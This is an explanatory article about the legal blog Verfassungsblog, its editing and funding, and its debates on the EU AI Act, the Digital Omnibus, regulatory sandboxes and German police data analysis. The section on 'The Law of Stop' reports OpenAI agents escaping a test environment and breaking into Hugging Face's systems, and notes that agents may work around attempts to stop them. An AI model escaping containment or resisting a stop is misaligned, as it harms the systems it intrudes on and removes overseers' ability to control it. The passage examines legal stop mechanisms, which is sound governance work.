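# Verfassungsblog and its debates on the EU AI Act, platform regulation and fundamental rights

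## What Verfassungsblog is, how it publishes and what standing it has

Verfassungsblog (German for "constitution blog") is an open-access website where legal scholars publish short analyses of constitutional and public law, in German and English. Its editors work from Berlin and value speed. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in spring 2024 that weak climate policy can violate human rights, they opened a debate on the judgments the same day. Much of the site deals with authoritarian pressure on courts and parliaments. It also hosts debates on the European Union's AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence, and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The editors state that they do not necessarily share the opinions they publish.

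Maximilian Steinbeis, a lawyer and journalist, started Verfassungsblog alone. His one-sentence post *Hallo Welt!* (30 July 2009) announced the first German-language blog on the constitution. He soon invited others to write. The subject widened from German law to European constitutional law, and authors now also cover India and Kenya. In 2011 Steinbeis began to cooperate with the Berlin Institute for Advanced Study, and the blog ran its first online symposia, which are sets of posts by different authors on one question.

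The academic partners have changed since then, and older descriptions of the site still list some that have left. Verfassungsblog's *Transparency*, its page on costs and funding, names two current editorial partners: the Center for Global Constitutionalism at the WZB social science research centre in Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg. Cooperation with a research network at Humboldt University ended in 2018. The publisher is now a non-profit limited company, the Max Steinbeis Verfassungsblog gGmbH. Steinbeis directs it with Verena Vortisch but no longer edits the site day to day. *Who we are* lists Maxim Bönnemann as chief editor.

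According to its donation appeal, Verfassungsblog had published more than 10,600 articles by more than 4,700 authors between 2009 and November 2026, and it adds around 1,000 articles a year. It recorded 2.6 million visits in 2024 and more than 3.5 million in 2025. These figures include repeat visits, so they are not numbers of readers. About two thirds of the readers are in Germany. The weekly newsletter has around 17,000 subscribers according to the donation appeal, and around 20,000 according to the newsletter's advertising page.

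### From submission to publication

Most texts appear on the daily blog as single posts on a new judgment, bill or dispute. Verfassungsblog also runs symposia (*Verfassungsdebatten*), which usually have 10 to 15 texts published over days or weeks. Every Friday the editors send out an editorial commenting on a current constitutional topic. Since 2023 they have also turned some symposia into books, which are free online and for sale in print. Verfassungsblog's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), lists 803 posts, 27 symposia, 92 editorials (half in German, half in English) and three books for that year. Two of the books were about online platforms, one of them specifically about the DSA.

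In its *Submission Guidelines* (2025), Verfassungsblog asks contributors to state a sharp thesis in the first paragraph and to use the rest of the text to justify it and defend it against expected objections. Texts for symposia should not exceed 2,000 words, and references should be included as hyperlinks.

Verfassungsblog's *Submit an Article* requires authors to disclose whether they used AI tools and for what, from proofreading to generating arguments. The editors generally reject texts with phrasing typical of AI. Under the conflict-of-interest rule, people with a legal, representative or advisory role in a matter generally cannot write about it, including employees of interest groups and academics who have advised a party. This rule probably matters a good deal for debates on AI law, because it keeps out lobbying but also some of the people who know the drafting history best, such as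 company lawyers and campaigners who worked on the legislation.

At least one editor then reviews the submission. If the editors want more expertise, they consult the Advisory Board, which has 23 law academics, from early-career scholars to senior professors, according to Verfassungsblog's *Advisory Board*. An editor edits an accepted text with its author in one to three rounds, according to Verfassungsblog's *What we do*. The published version carries a DOI (a permanent identifier) and normally a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. A legal repository keeps a copy for the long term.

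Verfassungsblog reports receiving several hundred submissions and proposals a year and publishing roughly 800 new articles, so many texts must come from authors whom the editors approached or symposium organisers recruited.

This process is editorial review rather than blind peer review. The *Directions for Authors* of Völkerrechtsblog, another German law blog, provide for double-blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a text and the author does not know who reviewed it. At Verfassungsblog, the person who judges a text may have commissioned it, will then edit it, and has reason to want it online while the subject is fresh.

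Because of that difference, the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that libraries and research funders use as a mark of quality, removed Verfassungsblog in January 2025, after admitting it in 2021. Evin Dalkilic, the site's head of publishing, printed the appeal and the rejection in Verfassungsblog's *Access Denied* (2025). The directory's appeals committee held that the site "does not consistently perform external peer review" and does not fully meet the criteria for scholarly journals. Dalkilic had argued in the appeal that requiring two external reviews would shut out nearly every German law journal. L. Ramson backed that point in a comment for open-access.network (2025), arguing that peer review is the exception in German legal scholarship and that the directory already accepts editorial review from journals in the arts and humanities. Elena Di Rosa, who handles the site's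 relations with libraries, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Who is In, Who is Out?* (2025) that the site does not want to be a traditional journal, and called the charge that it lacks peer review factually incorrect.

The directory has the stronger case on that last point, because the disputed word was "consistently" and an outside specialist reads a Verfassungsblog text only when the editors think it necessary. Dalkilic's comparison shows that the site is no laxer than its discipline, which is a good reason not to single it out, but this does not make up for the lack of consistent outside review. A post is therefore best read as a signed argument, usually by a specialist, that another lawyer has read closely.

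Verfassungsblog's handling of complaints is weaker. Since March 2026 it has accepted as binding the good-practice principles of Bucerius Law School, a private university in Hamburg. But its *Good Academic Practice* directs complaints about malpractice to its own chief editor and two deputies.

### Who pays, and for which questions

Neither readers nor authors of ordinary posts pay anything, a model known as diamond open access. The money comes from six sources. The annual report for 2024 shows how unequal they are:

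| Source | Income in 2024 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donations | €726,939 | 47% |
| Project grants | €464,634 | 30% |
| Academic libraries | €144,350 | 9% |
| Institutional cooperations | €80,663 | 5% |
| Fees for symposia and books | €29,889 | 2% |
| Advertising in the editorial | €23,580 | 2% |

Event fees and small items make up the rest of the roughly €1.54 million total. Donations had doubled in a year and were also funding a project on what authoritarian populists could do with state power in Thuringia, so the table does not represent a typical year.

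Libraries matter more than their 9 percent share suggests because they can renew their support every year. Verfassungsblog's *Information for Libraries & Institutions* lists 52 supporting institutions at €2,000 to €4,000 each. Forty of them contribute through a consortium run by the Göttingen university library, and the others include Harvard and the Constitutional Court of Spain. In the appeal to the DOAJ, Dalkilic had counted 58 supporters and feared losing many of them. The number has since fallen, but no evidence links this to the delisting.

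Unlike daily posts, symposia often get both their topic and their funding from outside editors. A scholar proposes a theme and a list of contributors, and at least one member of the Advisory Board reviews the proposal. The scholar is then responsible for the quality of the texts, which Verfassungsblog's own editors also review. In February 2025, Verfassungsblog's *Blog Symposium and Edited Volume* (2025) listed a price of €200 per contribution, with a minimum of €1,200, plus €150 to €200 per text for a book. By July, Verfassungsblog's *Verfassungbooks* (2025) quoted a flat €6,000 per volume. A symposium of ten texts with its book would have cost €3,500 to €4,000 at the February rates, so the flat fee raises the price most for small projects. Verfassungsblog's *Propose a Symposium or Book* calls research grants the ideal way to pay and promises to help editors without funds find them.

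Fees worth 2 percent of income give no outside editor leverage over the company, and Verfassungsblog insists that its editorial decisions are independent. The fees are more likely to affect which topics it covers in depth. A question that interests a funded research group can get a dozen essays and a book, while one that interests nobody with a grant gets only single posts, however important it is. In an older self-description, Verfassungsblog even recommended a joint symposium to researchers as a way to improve their chances with funders.

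Project grants, which make up 30 percent of income, may influence what the blog covers more. A Max Planck institute for research on crime and security funded half of an editor's position from March 2024, and the same cooperation led to the December 2024 symposium on the AI Act and security law. An EU-funded project called FOCUS, which ran until February 2026, paid for symposia and posts on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the deputy chief editor who covers EU law is also a researcher on the project. The European Commission, whose programme supplied money for FOCUS, also proposed the AI Act and enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. None of this shows that funding has changed anyone's conclusions, but it does mean that a large number of posts on a subject is poor evidence of the subject's importance.

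### Readers in courts and governments

In the Germany chapter of its 2020 rule of law report, the European Commission described "a widely-read platform for discussions on rule of law related topics" that had gained in importance. The sentence does not name the platform, but the chapter lists Verfassungsblog among its sources. The passage is about public debate on the rule of law, and the Commission did not credit any post with changing a policy.

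Court citations are firmer evidence, since a judge who cites a post has at least found its argument worth answering or borrowing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice cited Verfassungsblog in a judgment of December 2018 (VI ZR 439/17), and Poland's Supreme Court did so in case II PO 3/19. Dalkilic's appeal lists more citations, including in rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from 2023 and 2024 and in a December 2021 opinion by Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice (an adviser who proposes a solution to the judges before they rule). In its donation appeal, Verfassungsblog reports that the Constitutional Court drew on two symposium texts in July 2026, and that a judge at the International Court of Justice relied on one of its analyses in a separate opinion in 2025. However, a citation does not show whether the post changed the outcome of the case.

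Verfassungsblog has received plenty of outside praise, but some of it comes from partners. SUB Göttingen, the library that coordinates the blog's funding consortium, describes it as a "quality-assured academic blog" (*Verfassungsblog*, 2024). The European University Institute's School of Transnational Governance has called it one of the leading blogs on constitutional law in Europe, and the institute is now one of the blog's paying institutions. Ramson writes that Verfassungsblog is probably the largest German blog of legal scholarship and that few would dispute its scholarly acceptance. This judgment carries a bit more weight because Ramson was arguing about the directory's rules.

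The court citations of Verfassungsblog come from fields other than AI law. The Constitutional Court's 2024 ruling was about the federal election system and its 2023 ruling about state money for party foundations, while Rantos was dealing with European arrest warrants. Closer to AI law is a 2023 article by Johann Justus Vasel in the law journal *NJW*, which Dalkilic lists among scholarly works that cite the site. It discusses the Constitutional Court's judgment on automated data analysis, meaning police software that links and searches databases to produce new findings about people. Verfassungsblog's reputation in constitutional law is well documented, but neither that reputation nor one scholar's citation shows that its posts on the AI Act or the DSA have influenced a legislator, a regulator or a court.

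### The Charter, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The Charter of Fundamental Rights, one of three EU texts that recur throughout these debates, is the EU's bill of rights and has been legally binding since December 2009. Under Article 51, it binds EU bodies in everything they do, but member states only when they implement EU law. Authors who write about AI and platforms rely mostly on the rights to private life (Article 7), data protection (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 11), non-discrimination (Article 21) and an effective remedy in court (Article 47). A legislature may limit most of these rights, but Article 52(1) requires that the limit have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Much of the argument on Verfassungsblog is about whether a particular power or duty meets these conditions.

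The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns duties by role and by risk. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (Article 3(3)). A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes (Article 3(4)). If a company sells analysis software to the police, the company is the provider and the police force is the deployer. In his introduction to the security law symposium in Verfassungsblog's *The EU AI Act's Impact on Security Law* (2024), Christian Thönnes explains the four levels of risk clearly but places both definitions in Article 1, a small error that quick editorial review can miss.

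| Level of risk | Consequence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Prohibition (Article 5) | Predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime |
| High | Heavy duties for providers (Article 16) and deployers (Article 26) | Listed uses in policing, migration control and biometrics (Article 6 and Annex III) |
| Limited | Transparency duties (Article 50) | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
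| Minimal | No specific duties | A spam filter |

Most of the law's requirements concern high-risk systems. Providers must control the quality of their data (Article 10), design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), keep documentation and show that the system complies before they sell it. In many cases they may assess this themselves. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed these high-risk duties. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties from Article 53 onwards. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)).

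The DSA, Regulation 2022/2065, has applied in full since 17 February 2024, and its duties grow with the size and function of a service. A company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection (Article 6). No authority may require it to monitor everything its users post (Article 8). The company must let people report illegal content (Article 16) and give reasons when it removes or restricts a post (Article 17). Online platforms, except the smallest firms, must also run a complaints system (Article 20).

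The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Every year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights and elections (Article 34), and take measures to reduce those risks (Article 35). They must also pay for independent audits (Article 37) and give vetted researchers access to data (Article 40). The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

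Article 14(4) brings the Charter directly into dealings between a platform and its users. When a platform enforces its terms of service, it must have due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, which the Charter guarantees.

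## Is the AI Act too weak, too heavy or badly designed?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and three years of negotiation followed. Paul Friedl and Gustavo Gil Gasiola recount in Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that researchers and civil society groups warned of loopholes during the negotiations and objected to changes they saw as concessions to lobbyists. The proposal left deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, almost unregulated, even though how they use a system often determines whether it harms anyone. To close that gap, the European Parliament wanted deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models, which few people knew about in 2021. When Parliament and the member states considered adding them, the French, German and Italian governments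 tried until the last weeks to keep these models out of the law.

Matthijs Maas raised a more radical option in *Paths Untaken* (2022), during the negotiations on the Act. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some people suggest, Maas wrote, a legal outlook that gives weight to the long-term future might favour delaying or even holding back the technology. The Act bans certain uses of AI and attaches duties to others, but it does not limit how fast anyone may develop it.

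The member states' representatives approved the compromise text of the AI Act on 2 February 2024. Since then, some authors on Verfassungsblog have argued that the Act protects rights too weakly, and others that it burdens companies with badly designed rules. A more recent argument is that lawmakers have neglected ways to stop a dangerous system.

### Exceptions that weaken the protection of rights

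Friedl and Gil Gasiola published their assessment five days after that vote. They welcomed parts of the text but thought the final negotiations had wasted some of its potential to protect people.

Their main example is an exception to the high-risk category. In earlier drafts, a system counted as high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use, such as choosing job applicants. Article 6(3) now lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider must document this decision and enter the system in a public database. An authority that suspects a wrong classification can investigate and impose the full high-risk duties.

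Friedl and Gil Gasiola expect companies to interpret "preparatory task" too broadly. They also point to automation bias, people's tendency to go along with what a machine suggests, so even a preparatory step can decide the outcome. They doubt that authorities will have the staff to check systems whose makers have declared them harmless, and would have preferred companies to apply for a waiver.

The exception is narrower than this account suggests, because under Article 6(3) a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Software that converts application letters into a standard format could qualify for the exception, but software that scores the applicants could not, since scoring people by their personal data is profiling. The worry about staffing remains, because a provider can also be wrong, or dishonest, about whether its system profiles anyone.

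The final AI Act kept the fundamental rights impact assessment (now Article 27) but narrowed it during the negotiations. Only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit scoring or certain insurance systems must carry one out. Most private employers are therefore exempt, although the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Deployers must plan what to do if a risk materialises, but Friedl and Gil Gasiola wanted them to reduce the risk beforehand. Parliament also wanted deployers to involve representatives of the people affected, but the final text dropped this.

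The AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of ordinary models must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They have no duty to reduce discrimination or unreliable output. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce such risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. Friedl and Gil Gasiola saw the value of open models for research and competition, but feared that large companies would use the open-source label for models that hardly anyone else can afford to run or reproduce.

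A company that builds a high-risk product on an ordinary model takes on the high-risk duties for that product, but Friedl and Gil Gasiola argue that such companies often lack the information, money or technical means to correct a fault in the underlying model. This seems right for a small firm that uses another company's model over the internet, since it cannot retrain the model and sees only what the supplier chooses to document.

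They were most doubtful about enforcement. Outside biometrics, most providers of systems for listed uses check their own compliance. The negotiators left out mandatory independent audits, access for vetted researchers and fuller remedies for individuals, all of which could have exposed violations without much extra public spending. Friedl and Gil Gasiola still thought the Act could become effective if well-resourced authorities made many good decisions.

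### The Digital Omnibus and the fear of missing out

By January 2026, concern had shifted from gaps the negotiators had left in the AI Act to the Commission's plans to roll back rules. In Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026), Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan argue that a fear of missing out on AI had come to drive EU digital policy. They trace the change to Enrico Letta's report on the single market and Mario Draghi's on competitiveness, both written by former Italian prime ministers. In early 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised rules on compensation for harm caused by AI. In September, Draghi called for a pause in applying the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". Two months later the Commission published two bills, the Digital Omnibus, mainly on data law, and the Digital Omnibus on AI.

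Much of their criticism concerns the data bill. It would treat pseudonymised data (data with names or other identifiers replaced) as personal only for those who can identify the person. It would also widen "scientific research" to include commercial interests and create a new legal basis for using sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions, to train AI. Bieker and Nolan say these changes would remove protections from the people whose data companies collect. The adoption of the Omnibus on AI did not settle these points, because the data bill is a separate proposal.

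They made three objections to the bill's changes to the AI Act itself. The bill tied the start of the high-risk duties to a later Commission decision. It weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with. It also largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market, and they called this exemption an "amnesty" that would encourage companies to sell abusive systems before the rules took effect.

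Bieker and Nolan's account of the Commission's motives rests on speeches and policy papers and is less secure than their reading of the bills. The Commission could have proposed much the same delay merely to have technical standards ready before the duties applied. They also dismiss as spurious Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's claim that AI would soon reason at a human level. Progress since then, above all in mathematics, has made that dismissal outdated, but their case for protection does not depend on it, since more capable systems can also do more harm.

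Parliament adopted the Omnibus on AI in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. Vera Lúcia Raposo describes the main changes in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and counts seventeen months of delay for the listed uses, but the old and new dates are sixteen months apart.

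| Rule | Old start | New start | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one working regulatory sandbox per member state | August 2026 | August 2027 | 12 months |
| Ban on AI made to produce intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 | New rule |

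The adopted law partly meets the objection about the start date. It gives companies and the public fixed dates, which the Commission cannot change by its own decision. But these are the same final dates that the bill had set in case the Commission took no decision, so the legislature kept the longest delay the Commission had asked for.

The objection about existing systems needs a correction, because the exemption predates the Omnibus bill. The 2024 Act already exempted high-risk systems sold before the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly, and set a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities (Article 111(2)). The bill moved the cut-off to match the new start dates, which would exempt another sixteen months' worth of systems for listed uses. A company could sell recruitment software in November 2027 and never face the high-risk duties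 for it, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Bieker and Nolan were therefore right about the effect of the delay, and the effect is permanent because such a system stays exempt after the delay ends.

### Unfinished standards and scarce assessors

Raposo agrees that the Omnibus did not improve matters, but for nearly opposite reasons. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates, sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and puts fundamental rights so far ahead of innovation that it endangers Europe's AI industry. The delay leaves these faults in place, so companies "remain uncertain" for longer. Raposo does praise the new ban on non-consensual intimate imagery, because the legislature identified a specific problem and fixed it.

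The complaint about standards concerns Article 40, under which a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write these standards, have not finished them. The standards must also work across sectors such as health care, policing and education, so a standard that is useful in one sector may offer little guidance in another.

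Friedl and Gil Gasiola had criticised the same arrangement on different grounds. In their view, technical bodies are poorly qualified to decide questions of value, such as how much discrimination a system may produce, and industry representatives largely control an opaque process. Both criticisms can be correct, but the remedies conflict, because consulting more affected groups would make the standards more legitimate but probably delay them. Under the Act, the Commission can issue common specifications if the standards fail to arrive. A provider can also prove compliance without any standard, but this is expensive and suits a company with a large legal department better than a start-up.

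Raposo also worries about notified bodies, the organisations that member states authorise to assess products. Few of them can assess a product under both the AI Act and the other EU rules that apply to it. The Omnibus lets one body do a combined assessment, but this helps only where a suitable body exists. The shortage mainly affects some biometric systems, along with medical devices and other regulated products that already need outside assessment, because providers in most other listed uses, such as recruitment or education, assess their own systems. The compulsory outside audits that Friedl and Gil Gasiola wanted would protect people better but would also send many more companies to the same few assessors.

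### One threshold, two opposite complaints

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) (Article 51). Raposo objects that only a few leading developers can say with confidence whether a model exceeds this threshold. Friedl and Gil Gasiola objected in 2024 that the threshold covered too few models, presumably less than a handful at the time, and that it measured technical effort instead of effects on society.

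Raposo's objection is weak for a company that trains its own model. A common estimate of the computation is

FLOPs ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the values the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is below the threshold. Most developers are so far below it that a rough estimate will do. The estimate is harder for a company that modifies someone else's model without knowing how its maker trained it, and for a regulator who has to rely on the developer's figures.

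The complaint about what the threshold measures is more serious. A smaller model with better training methods can be as capable as a larger one, and a model of modest ability can do widespread harm if millions of people depend on it. The Act allows for this, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold and must adjust it as technology changes. But protection then depends on how actively the Commission uses these powers. Training runs have also grown since 2024, so the same threshold now covers more models than Friedl and Gil Gasiola expected.

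### Regulatory sandboxes and split supervision

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. It is meant to let companies learn what the law requires before they sell a product. Raposo doubts that many will volunteer. It is unclear who supervises a project that falls under several laws, and how the Act's permission to reuse personal data in a sandbox (Article 59) fits with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A participant who acts in good faith and follows the agreed plan avoids administrative fines, but remains liable for any harm and gets no tax relief or similar reward.

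The Omnibus added an EU-level sandbox, run by the Commission's AI Office, that gives priority to smaller companies. Raposo says this does address a real problem, since small developers struggle most with differing national programmes, but that it raises the old questions about supervision again. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had warned that the bill did not expressly require their involvement when a project in the sandbox uses personal data.

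North Rhine-Westphalia wants to be the first German state with its own AI sandbox. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten* (2026), Jonas Botta supports the idea but criticises the draft for giving supervision inside the sandbox and later market surveillance, which checks products in use, to different authorities. The draft also splits data protection oversight, and Botta sees no benefit in this. Botta expects a quarrel over responsibilities that would create more legal uncertainty than innovation. A company could follow one authority's advice for months and then find that another interprets the law differently.

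This supports Raposo on supervision, but some of what companies experience as the AI Act's complexity comes from national law. The Act left the state free to choose a simpler structure, and the state's lawmakers can provide the unified supervision Botta wants without changing EU law. *Italy's Constitutional Gamble*, published on Verfassungsblog in October 2025, raises the related concern that national laws like Italy's, the first comprehensive AI law in a member state, could bring back the fragmentation that the EU adopted the Act to prevent.

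### Whether complexity protects anyone, and whether delay repairs anything

Raposo's strongest argument concerns both rights and industry. Rules that are hard to understand favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", and people gain little from rights that authorities apply inconsistently. Friedl and Gil Gasiola could accept this and still reject Raposo's conclusion, because several of the Act's complications are exceptions that reduce companies' duties. For example, deciding whether a tool performs only a preparatory task takes legal advice, so the firms that can pay for it are the most likely to escape the duties. Removing the exception would make the rule simpler and stricter, but it would also apply the full duties to some harmless software.

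Whether simplification weakens protection depends on which provisions are simplified. Combining two assessments of the same medical device removes repeated work and leaves patients as safe as before, provided that the assessor is competent in both fields. Exempting older systems also makes compliance simpler for companies, but it leaves the people affected by those systems with less protection.

Delay helps only with faults that someone uses the extra time to fix. It could help with the standards, if CEN and CENELEC finish them before December 2027, but it does not address the limited scope of impact assessments or the weak incentives to join a sandbox. Schrepel makes a similar point in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) and proposes building revision into the law. Authorities would collect data on its effects, and lawmakers would have to revise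 it once reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level. The two triggers could call for opposite changes, since many incidents would be a reason for stricter rules and high costs a reason for lighter ones. The data would still be useful, because the main high-risk duties do not apply yet. Nobody has figures on how they work in practice, so claims that they will cripple companies or fail to protect people are still forecasts.

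### The means to stop a dangerous system

*The Law of Stop*, which Verfassungsblog published on 19 October 2026, addresses how an authority can halt an AI system that is causing harm now, a problem that neither stronger rights nor simpler procedures would solve. It shares its title and main argument with a longer paper, and Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, very probably wrote both. The post starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Slowing AI development, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, may give lawmakers time, but they would still have to use it to prepare for stopping a system and for the possibility that the stop fails.

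*Perez on the Law of Stop* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces a paper's abstract, which opens with two events. On 12 June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Weeks later, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The government relied on export control law and Hugging Face on its own defences, so no law written for AI played a part in either case.

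Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a technical device. Someone must have both the technical means and the authority to interrupt the system, and the law must specify what evidence justifies the decision and whose knowledge counts. A button is enough to stop an escalator, but a chemical plant must shut down in sequence, and a railway must coordinate a stop across its network. AI agents are even harder to stop because many actors share control, copies may keep running elsewhere, and the system may work around attempts to stop it.

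To test the theory, Perez had two language models from different companies independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where no usable stop existed, the missing element was legal or institutional in four out of five cases. Perez also surveyed 39 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume.

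The survey is the stronger evidence, because anyone can check it against the legal texts. The 80 percent figure does not measure how much harm a stop would have prevented, since some harms, such as a defamatory answer or a faked image, are done before anyone could react. The two language models may also make the same errors, because companies train such models on similar material.

The AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure only for high-risk systems (Article 14), and the Omnibus postponed this duty until December 2027 for the listed uses. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that Article 14 also expects too much of the people who oversee these systems. They must detect faults, interpret them and decide when to intervene, often without fully understanding the system, so their oversight may be empty in practice. Article 14 would probably not have helped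 Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and the Act generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market (Article 2(8)).

National authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system from the market, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. These powers work well against an identifiable company that controls its product, but are much less effective against a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded.

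Perez therefore proposes emergency powers to order interruptions at the infrastructure level, access to evidence for authorities and independent evaluators, and backup measures for when a stop fails. But the order to Anthropic cut off every user of two models, including people the government had no reason to exclude, and an emergency power over data centres could affect many unrelated services. Perez includes a fixed evidentiary threshold and a review procedure, which would make these powers easier to reconcile with the Charter.

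### A treaty with broader principles and looser duties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has taken a different approach in its Framework Convention on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. States must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess and reduce risks, and provide remedies for violations. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban (Article 16). This duty is closer to Maas's idea of restraint than anything in the AI Act, although states need only consider the question.

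The treaty fully covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. This choice makes it easier for states with very different laws to join, but those states may give people very different protection against a private employer or a platform.

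States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, provided these activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded entirely. The treaty is unlikely to add much for companies within the EU, because the EU intends to implement it mainly through the AI Act. The EU therefore plans to meet its treaty obligations in large part through the high-risk duties that have been postponed.

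## Automated decisions by police, border agencies and other bodies

Police and border agencies use many of the systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, but most of its duties for those systems will not apply before December 2027. In Germany, the limits on police software therefore still come mainly from the constitution. The leading case is *Automated data analysis*, the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023 on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg.

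Hesse bought the Gotham analysis platform from the US company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The platform combined three police databases with telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. About 2,100 people had access to it, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these cases, police relied on a power to analyse data as a precaution against serious crimes, without having to show a specific danger. The Federal Constitutional Court found this power unconstitutional in both Hesse and Hamburg, although Hamburg had never used its version. A separate power to analyse data in order to avert a danger stayed in force.

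The court did not decide whether the laws gave people enough transparency and legal protection or had adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued these points in enough detail.

### How the data and the method set the threshold

The German constitution protects people's control over their personal data, a right known as informational self-determination. An automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data it processes, including people it never flags. Police must therefore meet an intervention threshold, which is the degree of danger or suspicion that must exist before they may use a power. The more an analysis can reveal about people, the higher the threshold. The court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), describes these levels:

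| What the law lets the analysis do | What must justify it |
| --- | --- |
| Interfere seriously, for instance by building profiles from almost unlimited data | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight |
| Interfere less seriously, because the law restricts data and methods | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interests are especially weighty |
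| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or only locate dangerous places | The ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough |

An identifiable danger exists when facts point to a particular kind of harm and to the people who may cause it, even if the harm is not yet probable. Under the ordinary rules, police may reuse most data for the task they collected it for. They may reuse it for a new task only if the purpose is important enough that the constitution would let them collect the data again by similarly intrusive means.

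A legislature can make the interference less severe by restricting the method or the data, for example by excluding biometric data or data about people who are not under suspicion. A search for a known name is less serious than an open search for statistical anomalies, and the interference is particularly serious when a machine rates how dangerous someone is. Police may use self-learning systems only with special safeguards. The Hesse and Hamburg laws did not meaningfully restrict either data or methods, so the court applied the strictest standard, even though the software could not yet do everything the laws allowed.

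### A witness in a search for suspects

Suppose a woman in Hesse sees a fight outside a bar and gives the police her name, address and phone number. Her details go into a case management database that covers all proceedings, and the analysis platform copies them automatically. A year later, police are investigating a series of armed robberies and expect another.

Police may have a woman's phone number on file because she once gave a witness statement. If an officer searches for a suspect's number, the software compares it with hers and finds no match, which affects her very little. But police may also have lists of all the phones that were near each of several robberies. She commutes past two of the sites, so her number is on two lists. The software links the number to her witness statement, finds that she once shared an address with a convicted thief, and displays her as a possible contact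 of the robbers. If the officers had no suspect and searched for unusual patterns, she could become their first lead. Although every record is accurate, the police may now watch her home because she gave them a statement.

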